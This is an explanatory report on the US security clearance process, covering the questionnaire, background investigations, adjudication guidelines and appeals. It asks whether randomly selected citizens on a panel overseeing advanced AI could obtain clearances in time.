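# Security clearances for ordinary citizens: the US process and whether a randomly selected AI oversight panel could pass through it in time

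## What a security clearance is and who can be given one

A security clearance is the US government's formal finding that it can trust a person with classified information, which officials keep secret because its release could damage national security. Nearly everyone who holds one is a soldier, a federal official or an employee of a government contractor who needs it for a job. The applicant fills out a long questionnaire, investigators check the answers, and a trained official weighs the file against thirteen published guidelines.

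Nobody has tested whether people with no such job, chosen by lot to oversee advanced AI, could get through this process in time, because no cleared panel of that kind exists. Selection by lot, or sortition, fills a public body by random draw instead of election or appointment, much as courts summon jurors. Organizers of modern citizens' assemblies usually invite a large random sample of the public, then draw again among those who accept, so the final group resembles the population in age, sex, region and similar traits. The draw does not account for debts, drug use or relatives abroad, which matter a good deal to the officials who grant clearances.

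A panel could do some of its work without any clearance. Under President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as scientific and technological matters that bear on national security, or the vulnerabilities and capabilities of certain systems. An AI company's unpublished test results are therefore not classified merely because they are alarming or commercially secret. A panel would need the company's consent or a legal power to demand them. It would need clearances once its work involved the government's own secrets, as when officials test a model against classified material. Federal interest in such systems is growing. *Executive Order Advances AI Cybersecurity, Frontier Models* (Edwards, 2026) reported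 a presidential order on AI cybersecurity and the secure deployment of frontier models, the most capable AI systems.

### Levels, compartments and nuclear data

Classified information has three levels, based on how much harm officials expect from a leak. The official who classifies a document must be able to identify or describe that harm, and must choose the lower level when in real doubt between two levels. A person eligible for one level is also eligible for any level below it.

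The Department of Energy, which looks after nuclear weapons data, runs a parallel system. It grants "access authorizations" called L and Q, which its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* matches to the ordinary levels roughly as follows.

| Level | Harm expected from unauthorized disclosure | Energy Department counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage to national security | L |
| Secret | Serious damage | L, but Q for Secret nuclear weapons data |
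| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage | Q |

The exception in the middle row concerns Restricted Data, the legal name for data on the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition covers data on these subjects regardless of who owns it, so in principle it could include an AI model's answer to a question about bomb design. Because the department treats this material as more sensitive than other secrets at the same level, a panelist who wanted to read a Secret report on what information a model can provide about nuclear weapons would need a Q, which requires the same investigation as Top Secret.

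Some information has restrictions beyond the ordinary clearance levels. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research organization RAND, describes Sensitive Compartmented Information as a designation that gives holders of a Top Secret clearance access to particular compartments, not as a fourth level of clearance. Special access programs work similarly. Only a handful of senior officials can create one, normally after finding that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the usual eligibility criteria do not protect it well enough. They must keep the number of people with access reasonably small. The owner of the information can add further conditions, and the Department of Energy gives two common examples, a polygraph examination and a rule that the person have no foreign-born relatives. The rule about relatives would exclude some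 members of a randomly drawn panel even if they passed the ordinary process.

### Eligibility, access and need to know

People use "having a clearance" to refer to both eligibility and access, which the rules treat separately. Eligibility is a finding that a person can be trusted with classified information. Access is permission to see particular classified information, and Executive Order 13526 requires a favorable finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. A cleared person therefore has no general right to read all the information classified at their level.

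Need to know is the condition most likely to cause problems for an oversight body. Under President Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (1995), the basic order on access, whoever holds the information decides whether another person requires it to perform or assist in a lawful government function. If a panel oversees an agency that tests AI models, the agency's own staff would ordinarily decide which test results the panel needs. The order also makes an agency's finding that someone does not need access, or no longer needs it, conclusive, so a panelist could not appeal it. An independent panel would probably want its need to know written into law so that it would not have to argue for access to each document.

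The same order limits how many people an agency can clear. Agencies must keep the number to the minimum that their functions require, and with few exceptions they may request eligibility only for a demonstrated, foreseeable need. An agency could easily justify clearing a few alternates for each panel seat. Under the current order, it would be much harder to justify the obvious shortcut of clearing several thousand citizens in advance and drawing the panel from them, since many might never serve.

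A short term of service is less of a problem. An agency may grant eligibility for a temporary need, such as one-time participation in a classified project, if it sets an end date and limits the person to information about that project. Temporary eligibility fits a panelist with a fixed term quite well, but it saves no time, because the investigation must still meet the full standard.

A panelist's access ends with their term, but eligibility can last somewhat longer. According to *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), eligibility stays valid for a set period after a person moves to a job that involves no classified information. A panelist might therefore return for a second session without starting the clearance process over.

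### Other government checks

A clearance is one of several checks the government runs on people who work for it. Before hiring someone through open competition, an agency judges whether the person's character and conduct make them suitable for federal employment, which is called a suitability determination. For contractors, military personnel and people in jobs outside the competitive system, the equivalent is a fitness determination. Jobs labeled "public trust" involve no classified information, but poor judgment or misconduct in them could harm government operations or public confidence.

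These checks examine some of the same things as a clearance investigation, but Executive Order 12968 keeps the decisions separate, so a person can be suitable for federal work and still not get a clearance. Panelists who became federal employees could face both decisions. A simpler option would be to give the panel only unclassified material, however sensitive. The agency might then treat the seats as public trust positions and not require clearances.

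### Who can be cleared

A wider range of people can be given a clearance than the current holders suggest. *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), issued by the Director of National Intelligence as Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), sets the standard for decisions across the executive branch. It applies to "covered individuals", who "are not limited to government employees". The term includes contractors, grantees, licensees, experts, consultants and anyone else who requires eligibility and whom the definition does not exclude. It also includes people who work in or for Congress and the courts, when the executive branch conducts the investigation. A panel under Congress could therefore send its members through the same process.

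Executive Order 12968 has much the same effect, though in a stranger way. Its rules apply to "employees", but the term can include consultants, subcontractors, and any other kind of person who acts for or on behalf of an agency, if the head of the agency so determines. This wording doesn't exclude a retired teacher or a truck driver chosen at random. It does assume that the person works for the government in some sense, which is a slightly awkward way to describe someone whose job is to oversee the government.

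SEAD 4's definition excludes some people because of the office they hold: the President, the Vice President, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and federal judges appointed by the President. State governors can receive access without a background investigation.

Everyone else normally has to be a US citizen. An agency can give a noncitizen limited access if it has compelling reasons and the person has special expertise, but only for a specific program or project, and only if investigators can properly examine the last ten years of the person's life. Randomly selected people will seldom meet these conditions, so organizers of a cleared panel would in practice have to draw from citizens rather than all residents. This already makes the panel slightly less representative of the population.

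The other requirement is a sponsor, the government agency that asks for the person to be cleared. Walsh and colleagues explain that individuals cannot start the process themselves. For most people it begins with a conditional job offer, after which the employer's security office sends the paperwork. Nobody has a right to a clearance, whatever their position. So panelists could be chosen by lottery, but an agency would still have to sponsor each of them, certify the need for access and usually make the final decision on the clearance. If the panel were overseeing that same agency, the agency would have a say in who served on the panel.

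### The route for people outside the federal government

One program already clears people who have no federal job. *Executive Order 13549*, issued by the Obama administration in 2010, covers state, local, tribal and private-sector personnel with whom federal agencies want to share classified information, such as police officers, firefighters, public health staff, mayors and power grid operators. A sponsoring agency decides whether they are eligible. Their clearances go no higher than Secret unless that agency finds, case by case, that the person has a demonstrated and foreseeable need for Top Secret or compartmented information.

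It is unclear whether a panelist would count as "private sector" under the order. The order limits the term to people outside government who are critically involved in protecting critical infrastructure, and most of its examples are company owners, company employees and subject experts. The last example is much broader, covering other persons who cannot get a clearance through the program for contractors and who the Secretary of Homeland Security judges to need one. That wording would cover a panelist on its own, but it might not when read with the opening words about infrastructure, and a cautious agency lawyer could go either way. Congress has since made the broad reading easier to defend. The U.S. Code's *Clearances* section, enacted in 2014, requires the Secretary to open the application process under the order to infrastructure operators, certain industry bodies and "any other person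 that the Secretary determines appropriate".

In practice, the program has relied on personal selection. DHS's *Private Sector Clearance Program for Critical Infrastructure*, an older description, explains that federal officials act as nominators, who identify a suitable person, help them complete a form and nominate them for a Secret clearance. A federal rule reproduced by FindLaw gives the Secretary separate authority to clear private partners so that infrastructure partners can share cybersecurity information. Both arrangements suit officials who know whom they want to talk to, but a lottery would select people they don't know. Because of the Secret ceiling, each panelist who needed to see anything higher would also need a case-by-case finding.

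### What a panelist would be in law

The infrastructure program is probably not the best option. An agency could instead take panelists on as consultants, whom both SEAD 4 and Executive Order 12968 explicitly name. However, *Special Government Employees*, a guide to the ethics rules, notes that those rules generally do not cover independent contractors. Because the panel would be judging some of the world's most valuable companies, it would need conflict-of-interest rules from another source.

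Special government employee status is a closer fit for panel members. *Title 18* of the U.S. Code defines a special government employee as someone who performs temporary duties, paid or unpaid, for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. Congress created the category so that people could work for the government temporarily without giving up their private careers, and many members of federal advisory committees hold this status. A standing panel that met two days a week all year would use 104 days and stay within the limit, while one that met three days a week would use 156 and exceed it. A full-time panel would have to rotate its members about twice a year, and each new group would have to go through the clearance process.

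The path is even shorter for nuclear matters. The Energy Department's procedures, in the eCFR's *Title 10*, apply to employees, contractors, consultants and "other persons designated by the Secretary of Energy", so the Secretary could bring a panelist under them simply by designating that person.

Congress could also settle the matter by creating the panel in a statute that names a sponsor, defines the members' status and gives them a right to see certain information. It could even change the investigation requirement. The U.S. Code's *Procedures* section, which underlies the access rules, requires a background investigation before executive branch employees get access, "except as may be permitted by the President", so the President can already make exceptions. Short of such an exception, all of these routes lead to the same questionnaire and the same standard of decision. Legal status therefore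 looks like a solvable problem, but solving it would not by itself speed up anyone's clearance.

### The nondisclosure agreement

A newly eligible person signs Standard Form 312, the Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement, and completes any required security briefing before seeing anything classified. The signer promises not to disclose classified information without authorization and acknowledges that a breach can lead to loss of the clearance, a civil suit or prosecution. These obligations apply during the person's access and permanently afterward, unless the government releases the signer in writing.

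After only six months of service, a panelist would have the same duty of secrecy as a career official. They would carry it for the next fifty years, without a security office at work to ask what they may mention in an interview or a memoir. Executive Order 12968 adds a shorter obligation. People with access to classified information must consent to let investigators obtain their financial, credit and foreign travel records in defined circumstances, such as a suspected leak, and this consent lasts until three years after their access ends.

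The agreement would also limit what a panel could tell the public. Members could not explain a decision by pointing to a classified test result, and they could not take classified documents home. Under Executive Order 13526, when classified material makes up only a small part of a document, the writer should, where practicable, move it into a separate addendum and leave the rest unclassified. A panel could therefore still publish most of a report while the evidence for its most serious findings stayed in the classified addendum.

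## The questionnaire and the background investigation

The steps from the sponsor's request to the finished investigation file follow the same order whatever a panelist's legal status. The file then goes to an adjudicator, the official who decides on eligibility. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts more than 95 percent of federal background investigations, according to Walsh and colleagues.

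### From sponsorship to the finished file

The sponsor's security office sends the applicant a link to an online form and sets a deadline. Applicants can usually save their answers and come back to them later. The sponsor also chooses the level of investigation, and DCSA can reject the package if that choice is wrong.

Applicants must also give fingerprints, and the sponsor tells them how and where. The investigation cannot begin until the government has received and processed the fingerprints, so a panelist who finishes the questionnaire promptly can still delay the investigation by putting off the fingerprint appointment.

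The sponsoring agency then reads the questionnaire and runs the first automated checks, which cover credit, identity, citizenship, and federal financial and law enforcement databases. DCSA also offers agencies an Advanced National Agency Check, which OPM's *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan* says provides early results at no additional cost. (OPM is the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.) Some agencies grant an interim clearance at this point, while the full investigation continues.

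In the full investigation, an investigator confirms what the applicant wrote, collects records and contacts references. If the case requires an interview, the investigator goes through the form with the applicant in person, by phone or by video. The applicant must bring photo identification and may need other papers, such as naturalization documents, court records, or proof of what they owe in taxes or child support. Walsh and colleagues note that applicants can ask for an interpreter, an accessible room or an investigator of a different gender, which would matter more for a randomly selected panel than for most defense contractors.

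The investigator gathers information for an adjudicator, who decides the case. Nobody passes or fails the interview, and the investigator is supposed to record facts in the applicant's favor as well as any concerns. Investigators have no general right to read medical records, though they may ask a doctor or therapist to confirm that the applicant is stable and reliable. Once the checks are complete, the investigator submits the findings, and may contact the applicant again if the adjudicator needs more information.

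Some intelligence agencies also require a polygraph and a psychological or medical exam, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*. Most other agencies do not use polygraphs.

### What the SF-86 asks

People who need a clearance fill in Standard Form 86 (SF-86). According to *Security Clearance FAQs* from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, applicants must describe their citizenship, homes, schools, jobs, family, foreign contacts and travel. They also answer questions about criminal records, drugs, alcohol, unpaid debts, certain mental health treatment, civil lawsuits, misuse of computers and subversive activities.

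Many questions on the form, including those on drug use and debt, cover the past seven years. Applicants must also list every home and school from the past ten years on the form, OPM's *Questionnaire for National Security Positions* (2016). Other questions have no time limit, such as whether the applicant has ever held another citizenship or a foreign passport. Investigators can look beyond these periods when they need to resolve a problem.

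The investigation also involves people other than the applicant. For each address in the last three years, the applicant must name someone who knew them there, other than a relative or partner. The government may check federal records on the applicant's spouse, live-in partner and immediate family. It may also contact the applicant's current employer, even if the applicant has asked it not to. Investigating someone picked by lottery would therefore involve most of their household and possibly a boss who didn't know they were in the draw.

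OPM estimates that the form takes an average of 150 minutes, including the time to find records. It kept that figure in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposals, Submissions, and Approvals* (2023), when it renewed the form with an estimated 470,124 respondents. The online version opens follow-up questions only when an answer calls for them, so someone with a settled life can finish fairly fast. But Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues warn in *Guide to Completing the Vetting Questionnaire* that it can take many hours even for applicants who have already gathered everything they need. For a person who has often moved and changed jobs, their warning is probably more accurate than OPM's average.

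Knowingly giving a false answer is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. An adjudicator can also deny a clearance because the applicant deliberately left out facts, even if those facts alone would not have led to a denial.

### The new questionnaire

The government is slowly merging the SF-86 and the forms for less sensitive jobs into the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire (PVQ). The White House budget office approved the PVQ in November 2023. Clearance applicants will fill in three of its four parts. Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* and an analysis by ClearanceJobs describe the main changes.

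| Subject | SF-86 | PVQ |
|---|---|---|
| Cannabis | Any use in the past seven years, alongside other illegal drugs | A separate section that opens with use in the past 90 days |
| Mental health | Some questions ask whether something has "ever" happened | Many questions cover only hospitalization and treatment in the past five years |
| Debt | Seven years, with separate questions on gambling, collections, defaulted loans and closed accounts | Five years, with one question on debts more than 120 days past due in place of those separate ones |
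| Foreign contacts | Close or continuing contact with people to whom the applicant has ties of affection, influence, common interest or obligation | Ties of affection, romance or obligation, or people who know something they could use as pressure |

The cannabis questions cover more than the 90-day limit suggests. ClearanceJobs' *Marijuana Use and Involvement in the New Security Clearance Questionnaire* (2024) says the 90-day question includes legal use in countries such as Canada and Thailand. People must report any use while in a position of trust, however long ago. They must also report other illegal involvement from the past five years, including "receiving" the drug, so someone who last smoked a year ago may still have to explain how they got it. John Berry, a security clearance lawyer, told Federal News Network that intelligence agencies would probably get the same details from applicants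 through the polygraph.

The SF-86's tax question covers any failure to file or pay taxes when the law required it. The PVQ's version omits the reference to the legal requirement, so according to ClearanceJobs, a person who catches up before completing the form can truthfully answer no. The debt question would still cover a tax payment that was more than 120 days late at any point in the past five years.

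These changes would spare many ordinary applicants some follow-up questions, but few people have used the form so far. ClearanceJobs reported in 2025 that the government expected full implementation in spring 2026. Instead, DCSA began an internal rollout in April 2026 for people updating an earlier questionnaire. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) counted just over 300 PVQs from April to June 2026. The council, an interagency body that leads vetting reform, wants the PVQ in use for every kind of vetting by September 2027. According to its *Non-substantive Change Request* (2025), OPM plans to discontinue the SF-86 only after that transition. A panelist who started the process now would almost certainly get the SF-86.

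### Secret and Top Secret investigations

A Secret investigation relies mostly on records, while for Top Secret, investigators also interview people. According to *Completing and Reviewing the Questionnaire for National Security Position SF-86*, an older guide for contractors, the Secret investigation in the early 2010s consisted of checks with federal agencies, local police and credit bureaus, and it covered seven years. The Top Secret investigation covered ten. Both investigations have since been renamed, but the basic difference between them remains.

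At the Secret level, investigators normally interview an applicant only if something in the file needs explaining. At Top Secret, the interview is routine, and investigators also verify jobs, education and homes and speak to people such as friends, neighbors, supervisors and coworkers. Requiring Top Secret rather than Secret clearances would therefore lengthen the process and make it less private for most panel members.

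Until recently the government sorted investigations into five tiers. Tier 1 covered low-risk jobs, Tier 2 moderate-risk public trust positions, Tier 3 Secret clearances, Tier 4 high-risk public trust positions, and Tier 5 Top Secret clearances. The new system has three tiers, named Low, Moderate and High. Moderate covers Secret clearances and moderate-risk public trust positions, and High covers Top Secret clearances and high-risk public trust positions.

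The merger could help a panel that begins with unclassified work. If its members went through a Moderate investigation for public trust seats, an agency that later wanted to clear them for Secret would in principle already have most of the information it needed, though it would still have to decide whether they were eligible.

In April 2026 the FBI became the first investigating agency approved to use the new standards, and the council expects all the others to follow by the end of fiscal 2027. Until then, the standards that apply to a panelist will depend on which agency investigates them.

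### A first-time applicant

Suppose the lottery picks a 29-year-old who has had six addresses in ten years, including three in the last three years. She has cleaned houses for cash, driven for a delivery company and spent four months out of work. She froze her credit after a data breach. She has never worked anywhere with a security officer.

She must list ten years of addresses with no gaps, giving the places where she physically lived rather than a post office box. She can leave out two months on a friend's couch if she kept a permanent or mailing address elsewhere, but not if the couch was her only home. For each of the three recent addresses, she needs to name a neighbor, a landlord or someone else who knew her there. She also needs to name three people who know her well and are not relatives, coworkers or anyone listed elsewhere on the form. She may therefore have to find current contact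 details for six people before she starts on her employment history.

The cleaning work goes on the form even though she has no payslips. Walsh and colleagues tell applicants to include informal, "under-the-table" work, along with unpaid internships and summer jobs. She must also list her four months of unemployment separately. An investigator can contact the company about the delivery job, but may have to track down former clients to ask about the cleaning, which is slow if they have moved or don't want to discuss how they paid her. The cash income also makes the tax questions harder, because she has to know whether she reported it.

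All this gives an investigator more work than the file of a soldier her age, whose employer has kept records of where he lived and worked, but it doesn't make her a security risk.

Some mistakes would stop her case before an investigator saw it. The government may return a form that omits a required account number without explaining why, or that includes information from before the period it covers. Missing fingerprints can also cause a rejection. Gaps in her dates and guesses at missing details would slow the case later. The credit freeze would also slow it, because investigators may be unable to finish without her credit report, so she should lift the freeze before the investigation starts.

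DCSA and other investigating agencies together rejected 2.9 percent of packages in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, down from 3.4 percent the quarter before but still well above the council's target of 1 percent. Rejections took an average of 12.5 days to resolve, which comes to less than half a day per applicant when spread over all applicants. The delay matters more for a panel that cannot start until every member has a clearance, because a single rejection could hold up everyone. If 40 panelists each had an independent 2.9 percent chance of rejection, the chance of at least one rejection would be about 69 percent.

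The figure for a panel would probably be higher than 2.9 percent, which comes from applicants who mostly have an employer's security office to answer their questions. The woman in the example could call DCSA's Applicant Knowledge Center, a support line, or ask the sponsoring agency. It would be better for the sponsor to have someone check the form with each panelist before it goes in. This would cost little, and errors on the form are one of the few causes of delay that the sponsor fully controls.

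### AI in background checks

DCSA has begun to use AI in its own work and reports large time savings. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, June 2026) quotes an agency official who described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then bringing the result to a human.

The council's figures for the same quarter show that the average investigation took 57 days in the category that includes Secret clearances and 82 days in the one that includes Top Secret, down from 61 and 108 days the quarter before. Whole cases had therefore sped up, but not from months to hours. The council does not credit AI with the improvement, and it reports no comparison between cases handled with and without AI.

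A shrinking backlog may explain part of the gain. DCSA's inventory of open investigations fell from about 259,000 in late fiscal 2024 to 101,000 in early 2026, then rose to 121,000. The council warned that the increase could slow investigations again. "Months to hours" may well be accurate for particular tasks, such as sorting through records, but it seems unlikely to apply to finding a former landlord and waiting for him to return a call.

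An automated service with a longer record, eVetting, adjudicates simpler cases without manual review, and the council says it gets people to work weeks faster. By the third quarter of fiscal 2026, 39 agencies had adopted it, out of a target of 68. An agency that sponsors a panel might not be one of them.

Applicants should not rely on AI to fill in the form. The government expects them to answer in their own words, and Walsh and colleagues advise anyone who is stuck to ask a security office instead of a chatbot.

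### Checks after the clearance

Clearance holders used to go through a new investigation every five to ten years. The government has replaced this with continuous vetting, an automated system that regularly checks people's details against databases covering terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records and agency-specific information. People in the system must also report certain changes in their own lives, as well as behavior by others that could indicate a risk.

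DCSA stopped offering the old reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. DCSA (2026) announced in May that all contractors must instead submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their level of eligibility. A panelist with a term of six months or a year would not reach the five-year mark, but one who served repeatedly might.

Coverage is still incomplete. The council put enrollment at 78 percent in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, and at only 54 percent for people in public trust jobs without a clearance. It does not expect to cover everyone until September 2028, although Walsh and colleagues write that all federal employees, contractors and service members are now enrolled.

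Under continuous vetting, an arrest or a sudden run of missed payments could prompt questions in the middle of a panelist's term. The council lists follow-up on such alerts among the reasons that DCSA's inventory has started to grow again, so new applicants now compete for investigators' time with people who already hold clearances.

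## How adjudicators decide and how a refusal is contested

Under SEAD 4, adjudicators may approve a person only if all the information about them shows that eligibility is "clearly consistent with the interests of the United States". They must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), the directive for contractor cases, sets nearly the same test, "clearly consistent with the national interest".

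An adjudicator who is unsure must refuse, which reverses the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. The adjudicator is also predicting whether the applicant will keep secrets for years, perhaps under pressure, rather than deciding whether they committed a particular crime. An honest person with no criminal record can therefore fail, and a refusal is not a finding of disloyalty. The public may not appreciate that distinction, and if organizers announced the names of a panel before the clearances came through, anyone could later work out whom the government had refused.

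### The guidelines and the whole person

SEAD 4 sorts possible concerns into thirteen guidelines.

| Guideline | Subject | Typical concern |
|---|---|---|
| A | Allegiance to the United States | Support for sabotage, terrorism or sedition |
| B | Foreign influence | A contact abroad who creates a risk of pressure |
| C | Foreign preference | Acts that favor another country over the United States |
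| D | Sexual behavior | Conduct that is criminal or invites blackmail |
| E | Personal conduct | Dishonesty, especially during the clearance process |
| F | Financial considerations | Unpaid debts or taxes |
| G | Alcohol consumption | Drunk driving or drinking at work |
| H | Drug involvement and substance misuse | Illegal drugs or misused prescriptions |
| I | Psychological conditions | A condition that impairs judgment or reliability |
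| J | Criminal conduct | Offenses, with or without a conviction |
| K | Handling protected information | Careless or deliberate disclosure |
| L | Outside activities | Work that conflicts with security duties |
| M | Use of information technology | Unauthorized entry into a computer system |

Each guideline describes a concern, then lists conditions that could disqualify an applicant and conditions that could mitigate the concern. Guideline A, for instance, covers association with people who advocate force to stop officials from doing their jobs. The concern may be mitigated if the applicant did not know about a group's unlawful aims and left on learning of them, or took part only briefly out of curiosity. A panelist who went to two meetings of such a group as a student could still get a clearance, but she would have to explain the meetings.

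The adjudicator also has to consider the applicant's whole life, including the favorable parts, which SEAD 4 calls the whole-person concept. SEAD 4 lists nine factors for judging a person's conduct. Suppose a 45-year-old panelist helped friends steal a car when he was 19. The adjudicator would consider how serious the theft was, the circumstances (including how much he knew about the plan), how often and how recently he did anything similar, his age and maturity at the time, and whether he took part voluntarily. The adjudicator would also consider whether he has changed since, why he did it, whether anyone could use it to pressure him, and how likely he is to do it again. On these facts, the theft would probably not keep him from getting a clearance.

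The factors have no numerical weights. SEAD 4 calls for "an overall common sense judgment", so two careful adjudicators could disagree about the same file. A single serious problem can justify a refusal, and so can a recent or recurring pattern of poor judgment, even if no single incident would. If the agency finds reliable and significant disqualifying information, it can stop investigating without looking at the rest of the person's life.

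### Approval with an exception

Adjudicators also have options between a clean approval and a refusal. If the problem is not serious enough for a refusal, they can recommend approval with a warning that the person may lose their eligibility after further incidents. If it is serious enough for a refusal but the agency can manage the specific risk, they can recommend approval with an exception. Appendix C of SEAD 4 defines the types of exception. A waiver approves someone despite a substantial problem because the benefit clearly outweighs the concern. A condition adds a security measure, such as extra monitoring, limits on access or regular financial statements. A deviation allows approval despite a significant gap in the investigation itself.

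Conditions on a clearance would suit an oversight panel quite well. An agency could require a panelist to read documents only in a supervised room, which it might want to do with the whole panel anyway. A deviation could help someone whose old landlords and cash employers can no longer be found. But an agency has no duty to grant either, so it could refuse them to a panelist it did not want.

Congress has narrowed this discretion with the Bond Amendment, which restricts clearances for certain people, including some who have served at least a year in prison. Agencies can waive some of these restrictions in deserving cases, but they must record each waiver and its reasons.

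### Admitting a minor matter and hiding it

Suppose the lottery picks Ana and Ben, who were both fired from a restaurant four years ago for shouting at a manager. The SF-86 includes a question about firings in the past seven years. Ana reports hers and explains it in two sentences. Ben writes that he left to look for better work.

Ana's firing is unlikely to matter. Ben's answer falls under Guideline E, which covers deliberate omissions and false statements on a security questionnaire. The Security Executive Agent treats any intentional material falsification as a significant concern, because the process depends on what applicants disclose and lying to investigators may predict how someone will handle secrets.

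The whole-person factors also explain why Ben is worse off. Ana's relevant conduct is an argument from four years ago that she has no reason to repeat. Ben gave a false answer just last month, voluntarily and as an adult, to get a position of trust, so he cannot point to years of good behavior since. He has also shown that he will lie to avoid embarrassment, which is close to the weakness a blackmailer would look for.

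Ben may still have a defense. Guideline E covers deliberate falsehoods, so an honest lapse of memory should not count, though he would have trouble claiming that he forgot being fired. He could also correct the answer promptly and in good faith before an investigator confronted him with the facts. If he waited until the investigator had produced the restaurant's records, he would seem to be admitting the firing only because he was caught. It can also help if he answered falsely because of bad advice from a lawyer or someone else with a professional duty to advise him on the process, but a cousin's advice would not count.

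Candor can keep a minor problem from becoming a serious one, but it does not excuse a serious one. If Ana had admitted to a recent armed robbery, she would still have been refused. Members of the public are probably more likely than career officials to misjudge this, since nobody has told them that admitting something embarrassing is usually safer than lying about it. A sponsor could reduce the risk by explaining this to every panelist before they open the form, and by letting people decline the seat privately if they would rather not answer.

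### From the Statement of Reasons to the Appeal Board

Contractors' employees have the most complete procedure for contesting a refusal. President Eisenhower set out its main protections in a 1960 executive order, after the Supreme Court questioned the government's power to revoke their clearances without letting them confront their accusers. The Department of Defense applies that order through a directive.

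The government first sends a Statement of Reasons, which must be as detailed as national security permits. The applicant replies in writing under oath, admitting or denying each allegation. They can then ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) or let a judge decide on the written record.

At a hearing, a government lawyer has to prove the allegations that the applicant disputes. The applicant can bring a lawyer, present evidence and cross-examine opposing witnesses, but bears the final burden of persuading the judge that a clearance is clearly consistent with the national interest. An applicant who admits every allegation can therefore still win by showing that the concern no longer applies, while disproving half of the allegations may not be enough if the rest still justify a refusal. The judge's written decision must include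 a finding on each allegation.

The right to cross-examine has exceptions. The government can rely on a confidential intelligence informant without producing that person, and on classified records that the applicant may not inspect. It must give the applicant a summary of this evidence, as far as security allows. In these cases, only the head of the department can make the final decision to refuse, after personally reviewing the case.

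Either side can appeal the judge's decision to DOHA's Appeal Board. The board checks whether the evidence supports the judge's findings and whether the judge followed the rules. It does not accept new evidence, including helpful documents the applicant finds after the hearing.

The Secretary of Defense may refuse or revoke a clearance without a hearing after determining that the usual procedure would be inconsistent with national security. That determination is conclusive, and the Secretary cannot delegate this power.

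### Which steps a panelist could use

A person drawn by lot would probably not qualify automatically for a DOHA hearing. The directive defines an "applicant" mainly as a citizen who needs a clearance for "employment in the private sector", and a panelist serving the government as an individual does not fit that definition. The program also covers other listed agencies by agreement, and a senior defense official may extend it to other security cases. The department could therefore offer panelists these hearings, and whoever designs a panel should probably ask for that in writing.

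Without such an arrangement, a panelist would have the minimum protections in Executive Order 12968, which SEAD 4 extends to everyone it covers.

| Step | Contractor at DOHA | Minimum for other covered people |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Yes | Yes |
| Written reply | Yes, under oath | Yes |
| Lawyer | Yes | Yes, at the person's own expense |
| Appearance in person | Hearing before an administrative judge | Meeting with an adjudicator or another official |
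| Cross-examination | Yes, with exceptions | No guarantee |
| Appeal | DOHA Appeal Board | At least three people appointed by the agency head, two from outside the security field |

The process for contractors and the process for panelists differ most at the appeal. A contractor's case goes to judges who work for the Defense Department, though the department's rules require them to be independent enough to decide fairly. A panelist's appeal could go to people appointed by the head of the agency the panel oversees, and the agency head may also decide it personally. Energy Department cases are an exception because that department runs its own hearings, and its Secretary can apply the rules for those hearings to a panelist.

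Some decisions fall outside the DOHA program, including the withdrawal of an interim clearance during an investigation and decisions about access to compartmented information or special access programs, both of which frontier AI work might well involve. A case also normally stops when the person no longer needs access, unless a hearing has begun, a decision has been issued, or the person's clearance was suspended and they asked in writing to continue. A panelist whose six-month term ended before the hearing could therefore have their case closed without a decision.

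### What the courts will review

A panelist who lost every appeal inside the government would have only limited recourse in the courts. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explains in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025). Egan lost his job at a naval facility because the Navy refused him a clearance over his criminal record. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals. The Supreme Court held that the board could not review the substance of the clearance decision. It reasoned that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance", and that an outside body without security expertise could not reasonably second-guess a prediction about someone's behavior. The board could still check whether the job needed a clearance and whether the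 Navy had followed its procedures.

*Egan* concerned an administrative board and the meaning of a statute, but lower courts have since applied its reasoning to lawsuits. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which hears many cases against federal agencies, held that courts cannot review the merits of an individual clearance decision even when the plaintiff argues that it was unconstitutional. The same court has allowed challenges to the methods used. In *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Greenberg* (1993), it agreed to consider whether questions on a security form violated employees' rights to privacy and against self-incrimination. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), it left room for a job discrimination claim against the government where one of its employees had prompted a clearance review by knowingly giving false information.

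The line between method and merits is hard to apply when an agency has done nothing openly wrong. Suppose officials dislike a panelist's opinions and follow every required step, but refuse her over an old debt. To know whether the debt was a pretext, a court would have to judge the debt itself, which it would probably decline to do under *Lee*. Delay raises a similar problem. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reported on a man who claimed that his clearance had stalled in retaliation for complaints of disability discrimination. A federal appeals court in Chicago treated *Egan* as a limit on what judges may review, not on their power to hear the case, but still rejected his suit.

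### The clearances of people who oversee the government

An oversight panel would depend on the executive branch for access to that branch's secrets. A hostile agency could refuse a panelist at the start, or clear her and revoke the clearance after a critical report. SEAD 4 forbids discrimination by race, religion, sex and several other traits, but does not list political opinion. The directive also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

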